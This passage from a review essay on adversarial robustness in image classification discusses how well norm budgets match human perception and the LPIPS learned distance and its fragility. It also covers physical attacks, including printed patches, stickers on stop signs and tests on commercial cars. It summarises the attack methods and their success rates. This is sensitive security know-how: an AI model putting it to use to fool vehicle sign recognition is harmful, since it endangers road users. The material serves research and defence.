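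On the pictures designed around it, each network matched people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time. The majority vote of other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time. The average over the four networks has to be about 50%, because the two networks being compared always disagree and each answer matches exactly one of them. The individual scores could have differed, but no network did clearly better than its rivals. In a simulation in which people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored 85.5–87.9%.

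The results for 17 other robust networks don't have this limitation, because Reznik and colleagues didn't use them to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. There was no sign that the more robust networks agreed with people more.

This failure occurs outside the norm ball. The researchers didn't restrict the generated pictures to the neighbourhood of any photograph, and L-infinity training gives a network no direct guidance about images outside those neighbourhoods. A network can therefore be robust at 4/255 without having human-like categories.

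### Slight shifts and rotations

Ordinary photographs can look almost the same after a change with a very large norm, like the shifted stripes in the second section. Sharif and colleagues measured two examples, a dog and a horse, from Engstrom and colleagues, who had slightly shifted and rotated CIFAR-10 images. After these changes, a network labelled the dog "cat" and the horse "truck".

| Norm | Size of the change | Largest possible |
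|---|---|---|
| L0 (coordinates) | at least 3,010 | 3,072 |
| L2 | at least 15.83 | 55.43 |
| L-infinity | at least 0.87 | 1 |

The L2 distance is more than 2.5 times the distance of 6 at which people mislabelled 43% of the images designed to fool them. The harmless change is therefore much larger in L2 than the harmful one.

A larger budget wouldn't solve this, because a ball large enough to include the slight shift would also include a blank grey square, for which no label is right. If the values in an image differ from their average by 0.25 in root-mean-square terms, replacing the whole image with uniform grey is a change with an L2 size of 0.25 × 55.4 = 13.9.

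### Robustness in a small ball as a minimum demand

One can defend norm budgets as a minimum demand, robustness within a small ball, without claiming that they match human vision. If a tiny change to each coordinate turns "dog" into "ship" while people still see a dog, the classifier has made an error, even if the ball leaves out shifts, rotations and other harmless changes. Failing the test therefore reveals a fault, though passing it doesn't show that a classifier is robust in general. Goodfellow and colleagues make a demand of this kind when they argue that a classifier should ignore changes below the precision of the image file.

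The label-change results matter to this argument, because it is fair to demand the same label from a classifier throughout the ball only if the true label stays the same there. The results on shifts and rotations don't count against the argument, because they concern images outside the ball. The results on visibility don't either, because a visible change can leave the true label unchanged.

Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the distance from an image x to the nearest image that people would put in a different class. A classifier can reasonably be expected to give the same label to every image closer to x than ε*(x). If it gives the same label to every image within a larger distance, it must be wrong about at least one of them. Because ε*(x) varies from image to image, a single perturbation limit for a whole dataset avoids requiring such errors only if it is below the smallest ε*(x).

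By this standard, an L-infinity budget of 0.4 on MNIST is far too large, since people changed their label for 88% of the digits altered by hand. A budget of 0.3 fails for at least a fifth of the digits, and probably more, since the search may have missed some label changes. The argument mostly holds at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues fell 26 percentage points short of 100%, and if people no longer give 10% of the attacked images their original label, about 16 of those points are real errors. But the target should then be about 90% rather than 100%, because a network that scored higher would be giving some images a label that people reject.

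The argument is strongest for the smallest perturbations. Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3 with changes of about one brightness level, and none of the label-change studies found an effect on people with changes close to that small.

Training a network to keep the same label under small changes can have side effects, even when that requirement is reasonable. Networks trained at L-infinity budgets below 0.1 became worse at recognising changes larger than those in their training that turned one digit into another.

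Borji (2022) argues in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that limits on perturbation size have led researchers to concentrate on too narrow a class of models. An attacker doesn't need to hide a change if nobody inspects the images, so a classifier should also withstand visible changes such as blur, rotation and occlusion. Robustness to perturbations within a small norm ball still matters, but this is a reason not to treat it as the main goal.

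### Learned distances

If pixel norms fit human perception badly, a natural alternative is to measure distance inside a network. The best-known measure of this kind is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used it to define a budget. They compute it as follows:

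1. Pass both images through a convolutional network and record the activations in every layer.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the activations so that their L2 norm across channels is 1.
3. Divide each layer by the square root of its width times its height, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the layers into one long vector φ(x) for each image.

The distance is then d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂. This is still an L2 norm, but it measures a change in activations instead of pixel values. The original version also weights the activations using human judgements, a step Laidlaw and colleagues leave out.

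They tested the distance with a visibility study. Participants saw two images for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the images were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. When the two images were identical, people answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

When LPIPS used AlexNet, an attack's average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed the attack. L2 did worse than LPIPS, even when the LPIPS network had random weights. But the 0.94 correlation is between averages over groups of images, so it doesn't show that LPIPS predicts what people will notice in a particular image. This may partly explain why Sen and colleagues got such poor results from network activations, since they compared hand-made patterns on single photographs.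 They also used only the last hidden layer.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained networks against attacks with an LPIPS budget. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The StAdv attack moves pixels slightly, and the last column counts only images that the network still classified correctly under every one of the L-infinity, L2, StAdv and recolouring attacks.

| Trained against | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1 | StAdv | All four |
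|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 27.8% |

LPIPS training gave much broader protection, though the network had not trained on any of the four attacks. Compared with L-infinity training, it lowered clean accuracy by 15 points and L-infinity robustness by 20 points. The networks also remained weak against LPIPS attacks, the strongest of which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9.8% or less.

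### Attacks on learned distances

LPIPS depends on a neural network, so adversarial examples may fool it too. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested whether small perturbations can change the distance. They used a dataset in which people had judged which of two distorted images looked more like a reference image. They kept the 12,227 cases in which everyone agreed, then altered the image people had chosen until the distance measure ranked it as farther from the reference than the other image.

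The table gives the share of rankings that the attacks reversed, counting only cases where the measure had agreed with people before the attack. Projected gradient descent could change each coordinate by at most about 4/255.

| Measure | Agreement with people before the attack | Reversed by projected gradient descent | Reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
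| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS, another learned distance | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS matched human judgments more often than L2 did, but it was far easier to fool. One reason is that, by the triangle inequality, a perturbation of L2 size 1 can change the L2 distance to the reference by at most 1. LPIPS has no comparable limit unless the network behind it has a small Lipschitz constant. The DISTS result shows that a learned distance can be less fragile than LPIPS under gradient attacks.

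Ghildyal and Liu inspected the perturbations themselves and judged them invisible, but didn't test this with participants. If they are right, changes that people can't see may raise the LPIPS distance considerably, so an LPIPS budget could exclude harmless changes, as a pixel norm does.

Tramèr and colleagues proved a theorem suggesting that a distance that solves the problem will be hard to find. Suppose a distance always places images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels. A classifier could then store one labelled example of each class, give every new image the label of the nearest example, and never make a mistake. Finding such a distance is therefore at least as hard as building a perfect classifier.

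## Physical objects and systems in use

A norm budget assumes that the attacker can edit the array of numbers the classifier receives. Outside the laboratory, attackers can often alter only a physical object, such as a road sign, and a camera they don't control produces the numbers.

### What a sticker does to the pixels

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which researchers attached two printed bars to a real speed-limit sign, covering about 19% of its surface. Suppose such a sign fills a 32 × 32 colour image and the bars change every coordinate they cover by 0.5.

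| Norm | Size of the change | Compared with the usual CIFAR-10 budget |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 195 of 1,024 pixels | no standard budget |
| L2 | 12.1 | 24 times as large |
| L-infinity | 0.5 | 16 times as large |

The change is small only in L0, since four-fifths of the pixels stay the same. Even in L0, it is far larger than the changes made by many of the digital attacks described earlier. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) explains that physical attacks typically need larger perturbations because the change has to remain effective despite the camera's limits.

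An L0 budget also leaves out most of what constrains a sticker. It lets the attacker scatter the changed pixels over the image and give them any colours, but a sticker's pixels must be adjacent and its colours must be printable. The group L0 norm from the second section addresses the adjacency constraint by counting patches.

A count of changed pixels doesn't reflect the need for a sticker on a road sign to work from many viewpoints. As a car drives from 40 feet away to 5 feet away, the sign becomes eight times as wide and high in the camera's picture, so the same sticker covers 64 times as many pixels and has no single L0 size. Comparing photographs taken before and after someone adds the sticker doesn't isolate its effect either, because a passing cloud or a slight movement of the camera changes nearly every pixel.

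### Printed patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be small. They replaced one region of the image completely and put no limit on the values inside it. They also wanted a single patch to work in any scene, so they looked for the patch p that maximises

the average of log Pr(target label | A(p, x, l, t))

Here A applies a transformation t to the patch, such as a rotation or a change of size, and pastes it into image x at location l. The average covers many images, locations and transformations. The attacks in earlier sections mostly start from one known image, while this patch has to work on images the attacker has never seen.

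In the best-known demonstration from "Adversarial Patch", a network called VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put a printed sticker on the table, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also pasted patches digitally into test images, using 400 images for each of several patch sizes. The patches produced the label "toaster" far more often than a picture of a real toaster did, even on a network that had not been used to design the patch.

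The printed patch was less effective on a third-party phone app, where it had some effect, but only when it took up a significant fraction of the image. Brown and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had not adapted the colours for printing. They gave no success rate for printed patches, so the table scene shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

Brown and colleagues still used norms to disguise the patch. They describe an L-infinity limit on how far the patch can differ from a chosen starting design, and in their experiments they reduced its L2 distance to a tie-dye pattern. Both distances are measured between the patch and another design, so they don't limit how much the patch changes the scene.

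### Stickers on road signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked two road-sign classifiers they had built. One recognised 17 American signs with 91% accuracy. The other used a German dataset with American stop signs added and was 95.7% accurate.

Their method looks for a perturbation that works on average over many photographs of the sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light. A mask confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, and a separate penalty discourages colours that a printer can't reproduce. The method also penalises the Lp norm of the perturbation, but sets no fixed limit on it.

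They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. They then filmed some of the signs from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The table shows the share of stop sign images that were classified as a speed limit sign, the label the attacker chose.

| Alteration | Classifier | From fixed positions | From the car |
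|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign, subtly altered | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white blocks | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white blocks | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed five times, all from positions within 10 feet of the sign, so a change that works at one distance may fail at another.

These rates were measured under conditions that favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to both networks and cropped every picture by hand so that the sign was in the expected place. With more random crops, the black and white blocks produced the chosen label on average 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. They produced any wrong label, which could still be dangerous, 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

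A car also has to find the sign before it can classify it, using a network called a detector. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues showed that these road-sign attacks did not fool the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to a detector.

### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, but a success on one car doesn't show how common the weakness is. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four 2023 and 2024 model-year cars from leading brands in the United States.

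The researchers rebuilt three published attacks designed to hide a sign from a detector, one of them a later version of Eykholt and colleagues' method. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they developed each attack against two public detectors and tested whether it also worked on the cars. They drove each car past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

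| Car | Sign | Remembers a sign after it disappears | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | no | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | Stop | yes | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | Speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | Speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | Speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, each in all three runs. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other research models.

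Wang and colleagues think a major reason is the memory listed in the table. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign needs to work only once.

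If there are m such moments and the attack works at each with probability x, independently of the others, then

chance of hiding a sign = x^m

chance of creating a false one = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, these are 3% and 97%. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, in which case fooling 85% of the frames would be enough. Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of the first formula to six research detectors, and the average success rate of the hiding attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

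Memory can't be the whole explanation. Car 1 had no such memory for stop signs and resisted all six attacks, while Car 2 had it and was the only one fooled. The formulas also assume that success at each moment is independent, but the same sticker in the same light will probably keep working or keep failing, which would make hiding a sign easier than the first formula implies.

Three runs per combination is also very few. If an attack fails three times out of three, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. Wang and colleagues say that the daylight would have changed if they had done more runs. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023, but this counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four. They don't reveal which car is which, so other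 researchers can't repeat the test on the vulnerable one.

### False signs and later tests

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tried the opposite attack, in which a car detects a traffic sign where people see something else. They used an image generator to design pictures resembling logos or street art. In tests on two commercial cars, with ten runs for each scenario, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs.

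This fits the prediction that it is easier to create false signs than to hide real ones. It isn't a direct test, because the cars and the design method also differed from those in the earlier study.

A norm budget doesn't apply to this attack because the generator makes the picture from scratch, so there is no original image x from which to measure a perturbation.

A wrong label doesn't always change what a vehicle does. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried patches designed to look like stop signs to a car's detector. In several tests the car often detected a stop sign but did not stop. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of objects had no effect on the full driving system, which also tracks objects and plans a route. Robust accuracy on single images therefore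 doesn't determine how often a vehicle will behave dangerously.

The 2026 test with the printed bars used research networks rather than commercial systems. Four undefended networks classified photographs taken at four distances and were right in 6 of 16 cases. With the proposed defence, they were right in 12 of 16. The test is weak evidence about roads in general because it used only one sign and four distances.

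### Do attackers need a small change?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that few real attackers are restricted to making a small change to a given image. They group attackers by the inputs each is free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| An image that people can't tell apart from a given original | none found |
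| Any version of a given image that keeps its content | a pirated boxing match that viewers can still enjoy |
| Anything that looks innocent | a disguise that doesn't alarm security guards |
| Anything with the required content | an image containing a spam advertisement |
| Anything at all | a fake face for unlocking a stolen phone |

They looked for a real product or service where the first row would apply and found no compelling example. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed conditions close to those in that row, usually by giving the attacker a random test image and a limit on the Lp norm of the change.

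Their main example is the stop sign. Someone who wants cars to miss it can knock it over or put a bag over it. Either method works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. They note that Eykholt and colleagues' stickers are "small" only when measured with L0. Designers of self-driving cars already have to plan for missing signs, so they may gain little from a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

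The argument that attacks don't need to be subtle is convincing, but subtlety can still have advantages. A fallen sign is obvious to human drivers and to whoever maintains the road, while a sticker that affects only machines could stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers may benefit from being harder to notice, but argue that an attacker who can't stay within the budget is free to exceed it.

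### What attackers have done in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined evidence from practice, including 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection and the entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. They conclude that actual attackers "use simple tactics" to get past machine learning systems. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify an attacker who computed gradients.

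*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on this evidence when it argues that such attacks are impractical against software that detects network intrusions. Outsiders usually can't see the model or send it unlimited queries. But phishing pages and network traffic aren't photographs, so the evidence applies only indirectly to image classifiers.

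Records of attacks are also incomplete. Victims may not publish what happened, and some attacks may go unnoticed, since a single misread road sign would look like an ordinary mistake. The absence of known gradient attacks therefore suggests that they are rare, but doesn't show how rare. Counting the known cases can also overstate the number of malicious attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and warns that academics carried out some of them without malice.

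### When the change has to get past a person

Some attackers have to satisfy a human observer. A person posting an abusive picture of someone needs the victim to remain recognisable, and a person in disguise may have to walk past a guard. A small norm budget keeps the image nearly the same, which is more than either attacker needs. Gilmer and colleagues expect that an attacker facing both a guard and a face recognition system would choose a good prosthetic disguise over glasses that fool only the software.

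Ma and colleagues showed images to 121 people and asked whether each contained a real sign of the stated type. For the team's designs, 21% said yes, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Only 41% thought the designs were likely to appear in daily life, so many people might find them odd even if they don't mistake them for signs.

Norm budgets fit best when the attacker supplies a digital file. Someone who uploads a picture to a content filter, or to a commercial model that answers questions about images, chooses every number in the file. They can change the whole picture by a few brightness levels without a printer or camera destroying the change, though the service may still resize or compress the file. If people also review the uploads, a small change can help the attacker avoid suspicion. An L-infinity budget describes this approach, but the attacker could also avoid suspicion in other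 ways, such as cropping the picture or adding a border.
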